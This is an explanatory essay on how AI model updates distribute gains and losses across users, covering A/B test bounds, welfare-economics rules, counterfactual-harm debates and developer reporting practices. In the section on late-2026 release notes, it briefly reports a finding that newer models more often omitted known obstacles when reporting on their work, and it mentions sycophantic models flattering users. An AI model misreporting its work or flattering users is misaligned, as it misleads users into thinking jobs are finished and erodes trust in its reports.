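| Users | Old tool compared with no AI | New tool compared with no AI | New tool compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +5 | +4 | −1 |
| 40% | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Average | +3 | +4 | +1 |

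Neither tool leaves anyone worse off than having no AI, and the new tool has the higher average outcome. But replacing the old tool with the new one makes 60% of users worse off. The shares of people who lost in each trial, both zero here, don't show what share would lose from the update.

An update may also produce different winners and losers than the first tool did. Novice support agents who have worked with an assistant for a year may already have learned most of what they can from it, so the next model might help them less than the first one did. Several of these trials also used models that are now long out of date. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4, and Alibaba's used an assistant it developed in 2023. A stronger model might give struggling business owners advice that better suits their situation, or it might give them bad advice that is more persuasive.

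A few public studies come closer to testing an update. Lobentanzer describes a trial in which 238 doctors in California worked with one of two AI note-takers or with neither. Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Microsoft's DAX reduced it by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. These are rival products, not versions of one model. The estimates suggest that replacing DAX with Nabla would save time on average, but they don't measure how many doctors would be slower after the switch.

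In the Copilot experiment described earlier, Microsoft compared a current model with its possible replacement among real users and reported differences between group averages. The experiment with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 compared two generations of an image generator, but its participants were recruited to perform a set task, and its main results were also averages. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on real users in 2025 but did not publish how the effects varied between them.

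As of December 2026, no public study appears to have shown that a model update raised the average outcome of real users while leaving most of them worse off. Among trials of access to AI, the Kenyan trial comes closest. Half of its participants were in a group that lost on average, and the estimated average effect on all owners was slightly positive in one analysis. But that estimate was indistinguishable from zero, and the share of owners who lost is unknown.

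There is no documented case of an update that improved the average outcome but left most users worse off. This is weak evidence that such updates are rare, because an A/B test usually can't prove that most users did worse unless outcomes change a lot. An update that slowed most users by a few minutes a week would rarely change outcomes that much, even if a minority saved enough time to raise the average.

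## Whether the average, the majority or the worst-off should decide

A developer who knew how an update would affect each user would still have to decide whether the gains justify the losses. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules for such decisions, and the rules can give different answers for the same update. Suppose a product has 100 users and each user's outcome measures their welfare, or how well their life is going. The table shows two possible updates.

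| | Few-winners update | Grave-loss update |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 10 users go from 50 to 70 | 99 users go from 70 to 71 |
| Losers | 90 users go from 71 to 70 | 1 user goes from 70 to 10 |
| Average effect | +1.1 | +0.39 |
| Median effect | −1 | +1 |

Both updates raise the average. The next table shows whether the developer should release them under five different rules.

| Rule | Few-winners update | Grave-loss update |
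|---|---|---|
| Release if total welfare rises | yes | yes |
| Release if the winners could compensate the losers | no | yes |
| Release if more users gain than lose | no | yes |
| Give priority to the worse-off | yes | no |
| Release only if nobody is worse off | no | no |

The answers for compensation and priority depend on further assumptions, which come up with each rule.

### Total welfare and compensation

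Someone who wants to maximise total welfare assumes that only welfare matters, that one person's gain can be compared with another's loss, and that a point counts the same whoever receives it. With a fixed number of users, the total rises whenever the average does.

Many economists doubt that anyone can compare welfare between people. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons, partly by using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive.

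A deeper objection is that, even if the comparison is sound, gains to some people do not make up for losses to others. One person may sensibly accept a bad week for the sake of a good year. But in the grave-loss update, the user who loses 60 points gets nothing in return, and no single user gets the 99 points that supposedly outweigh the loss, because 99 people gain one point each. A defender can reply that if small gains are not added up, a developer might have to withhold an update that saves a million people an hour each because it makes one person lose a day.

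Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test in 1939 that avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread.

Suppose each loser from the few-winners update would accept $1 as compensation, while the ten winners are poor and could pay at most $8 each. The winners could raise only $80 of the $90 needed to compensate the losers, so the update fails the test, although it adds 110 points of welfare. In the grave-loss update, suppose the 99 winners would pay $1 each and the loser would accept $80. This update passes because the winners would pay $99 in total, but the test doesn't require them to actually compensate the loser.

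The test therefore favours people with money and can leave the losers with nothing. Its defenders answer that it measures only whether the gains are large enough, and that governments can deal with distribution separately, for example through taxes. A developer could do the same with refunds or credits, but this defence is convincing only if the compensation is actually paid.

The test can also approve a change and then approve undoing it, which economists call a *Scitovsky reversal*. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* discusses an example with two people and two goods. In a software version of it, the old plan gives Ann two text credits and Ben one image credit, and the new plan gives Ann one text credit and Ben two image credits. Both would rather have one credit of each kind than two of the same kind. Under the new plan, Ben could give Ann an image credit, which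 would leave Ann better off than under the old plan and Ben no worse off, so the change passes. But under the old plan, Ann could give Ben a text credit, which would leave Ben better off than under the new plan and Ann no worse off, so changing back passes too. The example assumes that transfers cost nothing and that at least one person would want less of these goods if they were richer, so it may seldom arise in practice.

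### Majority rule

A developer can avoid comparing welfare or money by counting how many users gain and how many lose. Each user then counts once, however rich they are and however strongly the update affects them. But the grave-loss update would pass this test even if the one loser died.

A supporter of majority rule could add a separate limit on severe losses. They could also point out that counting the users who gain and lose, unlike averaging their outcomes, leaves the developer little room to favour an update by choosing the scale on which outcomes are measured.

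Majority rule can also cycle, approving a series of changes that leaves most people worse off than at the start, as in Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that such cycles can arise when each option is judged only against its current rival, and that they disappear if the background alternatives stay the same throughout. A developer could compare every new version with the one users had at the start of the year. In the tuberculosis example, a doctor who always compared treatments with no treatment would switch to strong antibiotics but not then to weak ones.

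### Priority to the worse-off

*Prioritarians* hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. The points in the example already measure welfare, so they account for the fact that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A prioritarian still gives more weight to a point for someone at 10 than to a point for someone at 70. Egalitarians often reach similar conclusions, but they are concerned with the gap between people.

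One way to apply the idea is to transform each user's welfare so that low values count for more, then add up the results. The table shows the change in the sum for several transformations. Only the signs can be compared across rows.

| What the developer adds up or compares | Few-winners update | Grave-loss update |
|---|---|---|
| Points, with no priority | +110 | +39 |
| Square roots of the points | +7.6 | +0.7 |
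| Logarithms of the points | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| Only the lowest outcome | +20 | −60 |

The few-winners update passes every time because the ten winners were the worst off to begin with. The grave-loss update passes with square roots and fails with logarithms, and the principle that the worse-off have priority doesn't determine which is right. This is a weakness of the principle, but adding up untransformed points is also a choice. A developer can show the results for several degrees of priority. The Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, expresses the degree of priority as a single number.

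The worst-off people may not be the ones an update hurts most. If the ten winners had started at 90 and the 90 losers at 40, the same gains and losses would lower the sum of the logarithms by about 0.3.

These sums are practical to use because an A/B test can estimate all of them. The developer transforms each user's outcome and compares the two groups as usual, without having to know which users lost. For the same reason, the method can't detect when users trade places. If an update moves one user from 70 to 10 and another from 10 to 70, every sum stays the same, even though the first user has grounds for complaint.

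### Making nobody worse off

That complaint is central to the rule "first, do no harm", whose main premise is that causing a loss is worse than failing to provide an equal gain. In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) prefer a treatment policy that helps 15% of patients and harms nobody to one that helps 50% and harms 30%, although the second has the higher average effect.

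A rule that no user may be made worse off, taken literally, would block almost every update to a product with a million users, since somebody nearly always loses. Economists met the same problem when they tried to recommend only policies that hurt no one. *Welfare economics*, an online essay, points out that even the classic case for free trade fails this test. Hicks warned that such caution was "very conducive to the euthanasia of our science".

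The rule also favours whichever model came first. If users already had the new model from the few-winners example, the rule would also forbid going back to the old one, because ten people would each lose 20 points. Supporters can reply that people build their work around the tools they have, so a loss disrupts their plans in a way that a missed gain does not. They can also soften the rule by giving losses extra weight instead of forbidding them.

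### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, developed this softer version for medical decisions. They let the loss from a treatment that kills a patient count for more than the gain from one that saves a patient. Suppose a developer gives losses double weight in the earlier example where an update raises retention from 60% to 65%. The share of users helped is always 5 points higher than the share hurt, so

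score = share helped − 2 × share hurt = 5 − share hurt.

The share of users hurt could be from 0% to 35%, so the score could be from +5 to −30. The A/B test doesn't show whether the score is positive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by comparing worst cases. Releasing the update could be up to 30 points worse than keeping the old model, while keeping the old model could forgo at most 5 points. A developer who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should therefore keep the old model. Retention would have to rise to about 73% for this method to favour the update, and to 80% for the developer to be sure that the score was not negative.

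They applied their methods to data on 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a diagnostic catheter inserted into an artery near the heart. They estimated that the procedure raised deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average, though it may have saved some patients. Using the catheter on almost everyone could harm up to 30% of patients, and using it on almost nobody could deny help to up to 25%. Under their rules, fewer patients get the catheter as harm is given more weight.

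Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call this kind of harm *counterfactual* because it depends on what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. They contrast it with *interventionist* harm, which occurs when a treatment worsens the average outcome among patients with the same known features. Experiments can measure interventionist harm, but nobody can observe whether a particular patient suffered counterfactual harm, even afterwards. This means nobody can check directly whether a policy based on counterfactual harm succeeded.

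Sarvet and Stensrud also warn that if policymakers give extra weight to counterfactual harm when the outcome is death, more people will generally die. In the retention example, avoiding possible harm means losing 40% of users instead of 35%. Sarvet and Stensrud say they don't promote either approach. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

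A supporter can answer that the rule is meant to accept a worse average in order to avoid harming people. Measurement is a harder problem for the rule. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that an experiment can determine which policy is better under such a rule only if the rule scores each potential outcome separately and adds up the scores. When there are two options, every rule of this kind ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary rule based only on the outcomes people actually get. A developer choosing between an old and a new model therefore can't expect an A/B test to show which is better if the decision depends on which individuals lost. With three or more models, some rules that an experiment can evaluate rank policies in ways that no ordinary rule does.

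Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, object that giving extra weight to harm can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a player must play one of two games, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. Switching to the safer game would save the player's life with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and cause the player's death with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, switching scores (6 − 10)/42 = −4/42, so a player who follows this rule would choose the more dangerous game.

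Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that the problem depends on what determines who is harmed. In Russian roulette, the spin of the cylinder determines who dies, so switching lowers every player's risk and hurts no identifiable person. They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes. One fails in the sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the seventh who have a different condition. Switching antidotes would take a working treatment away from particular people. They propose averaging over the chance each person faces before giving extra weight to losses.

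Koch and colleagues reply that the original rule is coherent as long as preferences take account of everything that could have happened to a person. They think its results depend on the setting. For example, with the same probabilities, a judge who worries about needless burdens on defendants might reasonably prefer release to cash bail, even though slightly fewer people on bail are rearrested. They also find that there are several ways to average first, and that doing so can itself violate a standard axiom of rational choice.

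Model updates can involve both kinds of chance. If a chatbot gives each user bad answers at random, an update that makes them rarer is like the safer game of roulette. An update that makes the model worse at Tamil is like an antidote that fails in particular patients.

### Prospects and results

A *prospect* is what an update offers a user before anyone knows how it will turn out, and a *result* is what the user ends up with. Suppose 60% of users lose 1 point from an update and the other 40% gain 3 points, and nobody can predict who will lose. Every user then has an expected gain of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, although most will lose.

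The *ex ante Pareto principle* recommends an option if it gives everyone higher expected welfare than the alternatives, so it favours this update. The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case for judging options by people's prospects in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955). He argued that the impartial way to choose between situations is to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in them, and that a rational person would then choose the situation with the highest average welfare.

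Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't need this imagined lottery. According to *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022), the theorem shows that if society's choices obey expected utility theory and the ex ante Pareto principle, society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that the theorem alone allows some people to count for more than others. The lottery makes the weights equal because it assumes an equal chance of being anyone.

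In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) reject the ex ante Pareto principle for some choices. In their example, two children will go blind unless a stranger gives them both one of two medicines. Full sight has a value of 1, a considerable impairment 0.8 and a severe impairment 0.65.

| | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected value for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
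| Safe medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives both Adam and Bill better prospects, but Teresa cares especially about whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which child the risky medicine would leave worse off, she would choose the safe one for that child's sake. Since she would do so whichever child it was, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the safe medicine now, before she knows.

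The same reasoning applies to the 60/40 update. Whoever the losers are, 60% of users will lose 1 point and 40% will gain 3. If the developer would reject the update after seeing a list of the losers, it should reject it without the list. If it would approve the update even with the list, perhaps because it wants to maximise total welfare, the argument gives it no reason to change its mind, but it can't use its ignorance of who will lose as the justification.

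The argument doesn't apply if all users gain or lose together. If an update will either speed up all users or slow them all down, the best choice depends on which happens, so the developer has to consider how likely each outcome is.

Some people think an unequal result is fairer if everyone had an equal chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can accommodate this by including the chance in the description of the result. Teresa would then compare two considerably impaired children with one sighted and one severely impaired child, each of whom had an even chance of full sight, and she might prefer the risky medicine after all. Critics of this view ask why we shouldn't toss another coin just before handing over a prize, since that would make the chances equal again. According to *Assessing risky social situations*, one reply is that a single fair toss is enough if later decisions take it into account.

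Another objection is that competent adults might prefer the risky option. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that following an uninformed preference may not promote a person's autonomy, and that autonomy covers only choices the person has a right to make. They concede that an agent appointed by Adam and Bill might have good reason to follow their expected interests. A developer with paying subscribers is arguably somewhere between an appointed agent and a stranger.

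Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss a real case from 2009, when an American task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. They argue that public officials should also consider the women who would end up worst off because their cancer went undiagnosed. The grave-loss update involves a similar choice between small benefits for nearly everyone and protection for someone nobody can identify in advance.

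A person's prospects also depend on how we describe them. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is not fully defined as it stands. The same user might have an expected gain of 0.6 points when described as "one of our customers" and an expected loss when described as "a customer who writes in Tamil". A developer that has such information and ignores it can't claim that the update is a good bet for everyone.

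### Whether losses even out over many updates

Supporters of the average sometimes argue that if a developer releases many updates, every user gains from some of them. As with repeated use of a single model, this is true only if different users lose each time. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps releasing updates like the 60/40 one.

| Number of updates | Users behind if chance picks new losers each time | Users behind if the same users always lose |
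|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 34% | 60% |
| 10 | 17% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 60% |
| 50 | 1% | 60% |

After 20 updates, a user who gained 3 points k times and lost 1 point the other 20 − k times is at 3k − (20 − k) = 4k − 20 points, so only users who gained fewer than five times are behind. But if the same users lose every time, 60% of all users are down 20 points and the other 40% are up 60. The average gain is 12 points in both cases.

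Real updates probably fall between these extremes. Suppose half of the users have a 60% chance of gaining from each update and the other half have a 20% chance. In any one update, 60% of users still lose. After 20 updates, 31% are worse off than when they started, almost all of them from the group with a 20% chance. More updates won't help that group, because its members lose 0.2 points per update on average. Over many updates, gains outweigh losses only for users with more than a 25% chance of gaining each time.

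Users' languages, jobs and working habits change slowly, so someone who is worse off after one update may well lose from the next for the same reason. A developer can check whether the same groups have negative average effects in successive A/B tests. Users who lose early may also leave before an update that would benefit them.

The pattern is different for rare, grave losses. Suppose, as in the grave-loss example, that every update takes 60 points from a random 1% of users and gives everyone else 1 point. After one update, 1% of users have a net loss. The share rises to 18% after 20 updates and 39% after 50, because more people have suffered a grave loss that their small gains don't yet cover. It then falls to 26% after 100 updates. If the loss is a death or a lasting injury, no number of later updates will make up for it.

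### Letting users keep the old model

The rules conflict less if users can choose between the two models. In the few-winners example, the ten winners could switch and the other 90 could stay. The average effect would rise from +1.1 to +2, nobody would lose, and the update would pass under all five rules.

This works only if users can tell which model is better for them. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, analyse an extreme example that Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl invented, about men with a deadly disease. If no one takes the treatment, 79% die, and if everyone takes it, 51% die. But the treatment helps only men who would have chosen it and harms only men who would have refused it, so if each man decides for himself, 30% die. Sarvet and Stensrud remark that these patients are exceptionally good at avoiding the choice that would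 kill them.

Users of AI models are often worse judges of what helps them, as the programmers in the METR trial were, and people may stay with a sycophantic model because it flatters them. Choice therefore protects users best from losses they notice quickly, such as slower answers or a broken workflow. It does little for the one user in the grave-loss example if that user can't foresee the loss.

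Choice may still have value for people who choose badly. Gelman and Mikhaeil note that people can resist a clear improvement if it seems to reduce their power or status, and that change has drawbacks of its own. Keeping the old model available for a few months would at least let users finish their projects and learn how to work with the new one.

Keeping the old model available costs the developer money, because it must reserve computing capacity for that model and fix safety problems in two models instead of one. Some of these costs are fixed, so the cost per user rises as people leave the old model. Most users had left GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired it. Keeping the old model may also leave users with a model that has known faults.

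In the few-winners example, keeping the old model available spares its 90 users a total loss of 90 points. On the total-welfare view, this is worthwhile only if the same resources couldn't produce more than 90 points elsewhere, such as by fixing what makes the new model worse for those users. Someone who puts avoiding harm first would accept a higher cost. If the developer raises everyone's prices to cover the cost, some users may still end up worse off. If it charges only those who switch to the new model, the winners actually compensate the losers, as long as the new model is still worth the price to the winners.

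## What an evaluation report should show

When a developer replaces a model, it usually publishes a release note, which describes the new model's benefits, and a *system card*, which gives the results of the developer's own tests. In the examples from late 2026, the prominent figures are scores or rates over prompts, answers and tasks. They rarely show what happened to individual users.

### What developers reported in late 2026

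The results closest to user outcomes in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concern health advice and factual errors. OpenAI tested health advice with HealthBench, which scores a model's answers against a list of criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on the version for clinicians, 4.2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These scores are adjusted for length. Long answers can meet more of the criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI deducts points from answers above 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. The adjustment can affect whether an update looks like an improvement, as it does for an earlier update on the general version of the test.

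| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Score before adjustment | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Average length (characters) | 2,313 | 1,764 |
| Score after adjustment | 56.5 | 57.0 |

OpenAI publishes both scores, so readers can see that GPT-5.6 Sol met fewer of the criteria but used fewer words. That update may have helped people who wanted a quick answer and hurt those who needed the missing details.

To test for factual errors, OpenAI reran conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged one, which is good evidence that it fixes known errors. But the test leaves out conversations that used to go well, so it can't reveal new errors in them. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) instead uses prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. That avoids the problem,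 but gives people who use ChatGPT more a greater influence on the result.

OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra with a "Pareto improvement" in safety. Economists use this term for a change that benefits somebody and hurts nobody. Here it means that two rates improved: the model handles harmful requests safely more often, and it is more helpful with legitimate ones. Some users could still be worse off, because the new model may refuse some legitimate requests that the old one would have answered.

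A large enough improvement in a rate can support a claim about most users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while free and Go users got a different default model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (Van Weelie, 2026) reports that responses with a factual error were about 68% less common with the updated Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

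Suppose 100 subscribers each get ten answers, and the error rate falls by 68%, from 10% to 3.2%. The number of wrong answers falls from 100 to 32. A subscriber must get at least one wrong answer from the new model to be worse off, so at most 32 subscribers are. The lower error rate doesn't mean that most subscribers gained, because ten people could have received all 100 of the old errors. With heavier use, more subscribers could be worse off. If each gets 40 answers, the new model gives 128 wrong answers, enough to leave 90 subscribers worse off if the other ten had received all the old errors.

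Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports gains and losses that nearly cancel out. On factual questions that must be answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Someone who checks every answer may prefer the new model, while someone who trusts every answer may be better off with the old one. Readers can see this because the card reports the two changes separately, and they could not have seen it from the net score alone.

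Release notes make broader claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says the new models perform better on demanding tasks with less output, "so you can get more done within your usage limits". According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. That result supports a claim about the average score on those tasks, but the "you" in OpenAI's announcement could be any reader.

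However, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models ended too early. OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, lists OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. As a result, a user could wrongly believe that a job is finished, and a better average score could understate that user's loss.

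Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the models produce output "up to 30% faster" than their predecessors. This is a maximum, so it would still be true if most users saw a much smaller change. The paper also states that testers found the models clearer, which could mean nearly all of them or only some.

### What the law requires

Current law doesn't appear to require developers to report how an update's gains and losses are distributed among users. Anthropic says it follows two sets of rules for its models, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The European code covers documentation, copyright and "systemic"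 risks, such as help with building weapons. An update that slowed most users down a little would be outside the main focus of both.

The EU's AI Act comes closer in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must come with instructions that describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the groups of people it is meant for. A developer could meet that requirement with an average for each group, without comparing the system with its previous version.

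Consumer law may matter more for release notes. The US Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so a developer that advertises "most users finish more work" would need evidence about most users. The rule also gives developers a reason to prefer vague claims, such as "get more done", which are harder to disprove.

### LinkedIn's inequality tests

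LinkedIn began looking beyond averages without any such duty. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company added a measure of inequality to its A/B tests. Every month a team calculated the measure for all experiments and picked out those that had raised or lowered inequality the most. The team then met the people who ran those experiments to find out whether they had intended the change.

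The measure is the *Atkinson index*, which economists mostly use to compare incomes. If x is a user's outcome, the index is

A = 1 − [mean of x^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of x),

where ε, which can't be exactly 1 in this version of the formula, represents how much the person using the index dislikes inequality. Suppose two users finish 10 and 40 tasks, and ε is 0.5. The mean of the square roots is 4.74, and its square is 22.5. Someone with this value of ε would therefore be equally satisfied if both users finished 22.5 tasks. That is 10% less than the actual mean of 25, so the index is 0.1. If both users finished the same number, it would be 0.

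A developer who publishes the index has to publish ε with it, because ε depends on how many sessions a person would give up to spread them more evenly among users. LinkedIn chose ε by asking people to imagine running a company that expects a million sessions a week, with half of its users accounting for 95% of them. Engineers can reduce that share to 70%, but the total number of sessions would fall. The lowest total a person would accept determines their ε. Someone who would accept a drop to about 910,000 sessions has an ε of 0.2, and someone who would accept a drop to 750,000 has an ε of 0.5.

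LinkedIn analysed thousands of experiments and found that changes that were neutral on average often still affected some members. For example, engineers who replace part of a site's infrastructure usually check that the averages stay the same. Inequality often changed anyway, although Saint-Jacques and colleagues don't give the share of experiments in which this happened. In one case, promoting a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Improvements to speed and reliability tended to reduce inequality, perhaps because the least active members have slower devices and connections.

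With the index, a developer doesn't have to guess in advance which groups an update might hurt. LinkedIn looks for affected groups only after a change in the index suggests that there are some. Among thousands of experiments, though, some of the largest changes will be flukes, so a developer should repeat a flagged experiment before drawing conclusions from it.

The result also depends on who takes part in the test. Suppose a site has three equal-sized groups of users, who make 1, 8 and 10 visits a week. The company tests a feature on the two more active groups, and the feature raises the middle group from 8 visits to 10. With ε at 0.5, the index in the test falls from 0.003 to 0, but across the whole site it rises from 0.143 to 0.148, because the least active group is now further behind the average. Saint-Jacques and colleagues correct for this by combining the test results with data on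 users outside the test. A developer who tests a model only on paying subscribers could make the same correction.

The index's main weakness is that, like the sums prioritarians use, it doesn't change when users trade places. Suppose four users finish 10, 20, 30 and 40 tasks with the old model, and 40, 10, 20 and 30 with the new one. The mean and the index stay the same, but three of the four users finish ten fewer tasks. The index can even improve when nearly everyone loses. In the few-winners update from the discussion of ethics, the average rises and everyone ends up with 70 points, so the index is 0, its best possible value. LinkedIn's team would have had good reason to count that update as a success, although it leaves 90% of users worse off.

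### Percentiles and cumulative curves

Machine learning researchers sometimes report a low percentile of users' results alongside the average. Amazon-WILDS, one of a collection of tests that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, measures how accurately software predicts a product review's star rating from its text. The researchers calculate accuracy separately for each reviewer and report the 10th percentile. A standard model was right about 72% of the time on average, but about 54% of the time for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

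Part of that gap is noise, because the test has only about 75 reviews from each person. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 65%. The actual figure is much lower, so the model really is less accurate for some reviewers.

This measure is easy to adopt because it needs only a user identifier for each test item. But like any comparison of percentiles, it doesn't show how an update affects individual users. A developer who replays each user's prompts through both models can also report the 10th percentile of the individual effects on accuracy. If that percentile is −3 points, about a tenth of users lost 3 points or more.

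Drug regulators have dealt with a related problem. Patients in a trial often rate their own symptoms, and companies like to report how many "responded", meaning improved by more than some threshold. In guidance from 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends plotting the whole distribution of patients' changes as a cumulative curve for each treatment, which avoids relying on one threshold. The invented figures below show why this helps.

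| Improvement in pain score | Patients on the drug | Patients on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 70% | 60% |
| At least 2 points | 45% | 44% |
| At least 3 points | 30% | 18% |
| At least 4 points | 10% | 9% |

A company that chose its threshold after seeing these results would define a response as 3 points and report 30% against 18%. With a threshold of 2 points, the drug seems to do almost nothing. A curve shows the results at every threshold, so the company can't hide the unfavourable ones.

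A developer could publish one such curve for each model, showing the share of users at or below each outcome. Readers could then calculate the bounds on the share of users made worse off and check them against the developer's reported bounds.

### A model report

Suppose a company with 5 million users plans to update its AI assistant. It runs a four-week A/B test with 100,000 users in each group. Before the test, it decides to measure how many tasks each user finishes, to count a change of ten tasks or more as a gain or loss, and to report separately on people who mainly write (80% of users) and people who mainly code (20%). Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every user finishes 10, 20, 30, 40 or 60 tasks.

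| Tasks finished | Writers, old model | Writers, new model | Coders, old model | Coders, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 30 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 40 | 25% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Mean | 25 | 23.5 | 25 | 41 |

The company also runs a switching trial, in which 2,000 volunteers switch between the models in random order for 16 weeks. The next table lists the results and the claims they support.

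| Measure | Result | What the company can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect per user | +2.0 tasks (95% interval 1.9 to 2.1) | "Users finished 8% more tasks on average." |
| Average effect per conversation | +0.056 tasks | "Across all conversations, users finished 8% more tasks per conversation." |
| Average effect on writers | −1.5 tasks (−1.6 to −1.4) | "Writers finished fewer tasks on average." |
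| Average effect on coders | +16 tasks (15.7 to 16.3) | "Coders finished many more tasks on average." |
| Share who lost ten tasks or more | 4% to 68% | "At least 4% of users finished at least ten fewer tasks." |
| Share who gained ten tasks or more | 8% to 74% | "At least 8% of users finished at least ten more tasks." |
| Share who changed by less than ten tasks | 0% to 88% | "At least 12% of users saw a change of ten tasks or more." |
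| The same three shares in the switching trial | 17% lost, 16% gained, 67% changed less (each ±3 points) | "About two-thirds of volunteers saw little change." |
| Average effect on the worst-affected 10% | −30 to −10 tasks | "The worst-affected tenth lost at least ten tasks on average." |
| Users who permanently lost files | 4 of 100,000 with the new model, 1 of 100,000 with the old | "We can't yet tell whether the new model makes this more common." |

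The company can't claim that most users finish more tasks. The A/B test doesn't show whether they do, and the switching trial suggests that only about a sixth of users gain ten tasks or more. The company also can't claim that more users gained than lost, because 16% and 17% are too close to tell apart.

**Users and conversations.** Suppose writers have 20 conversations in the four weeks and coders have 100, whichever model they use. Coders then account for 56% of conversations but 20% of users. If the company instead calculates tasks per conversation for each user and then averages across users, the result falls by 0.028. The report should give both figures, or at least state which one it uses.

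**Gains and losses.** The limits on the shares come from applying the bounds for A/B tests to writers and coders separately. For example, 30% of writers finish only 10 tasks with the new model, compared with 25% before, so at least 5% of writers, or 4% of all users, must be worse off. With 100,000 users in each group, sampling error widens these ranges by less than a percentage point. The switching trial gives narrower estimates, but its volunteers may be unusually interested in new models. The report should also state what distribution of effects the company assumed when it removed noise from the volunteers' results.

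The ten-task threshold is arbitrary, as any threshold would be, but the company chose it before seeing the data, and readers can use the table of outcomes to try another. For example, they can work out from the table that the test doesn't prove there were any losses of 20 tasks or more.

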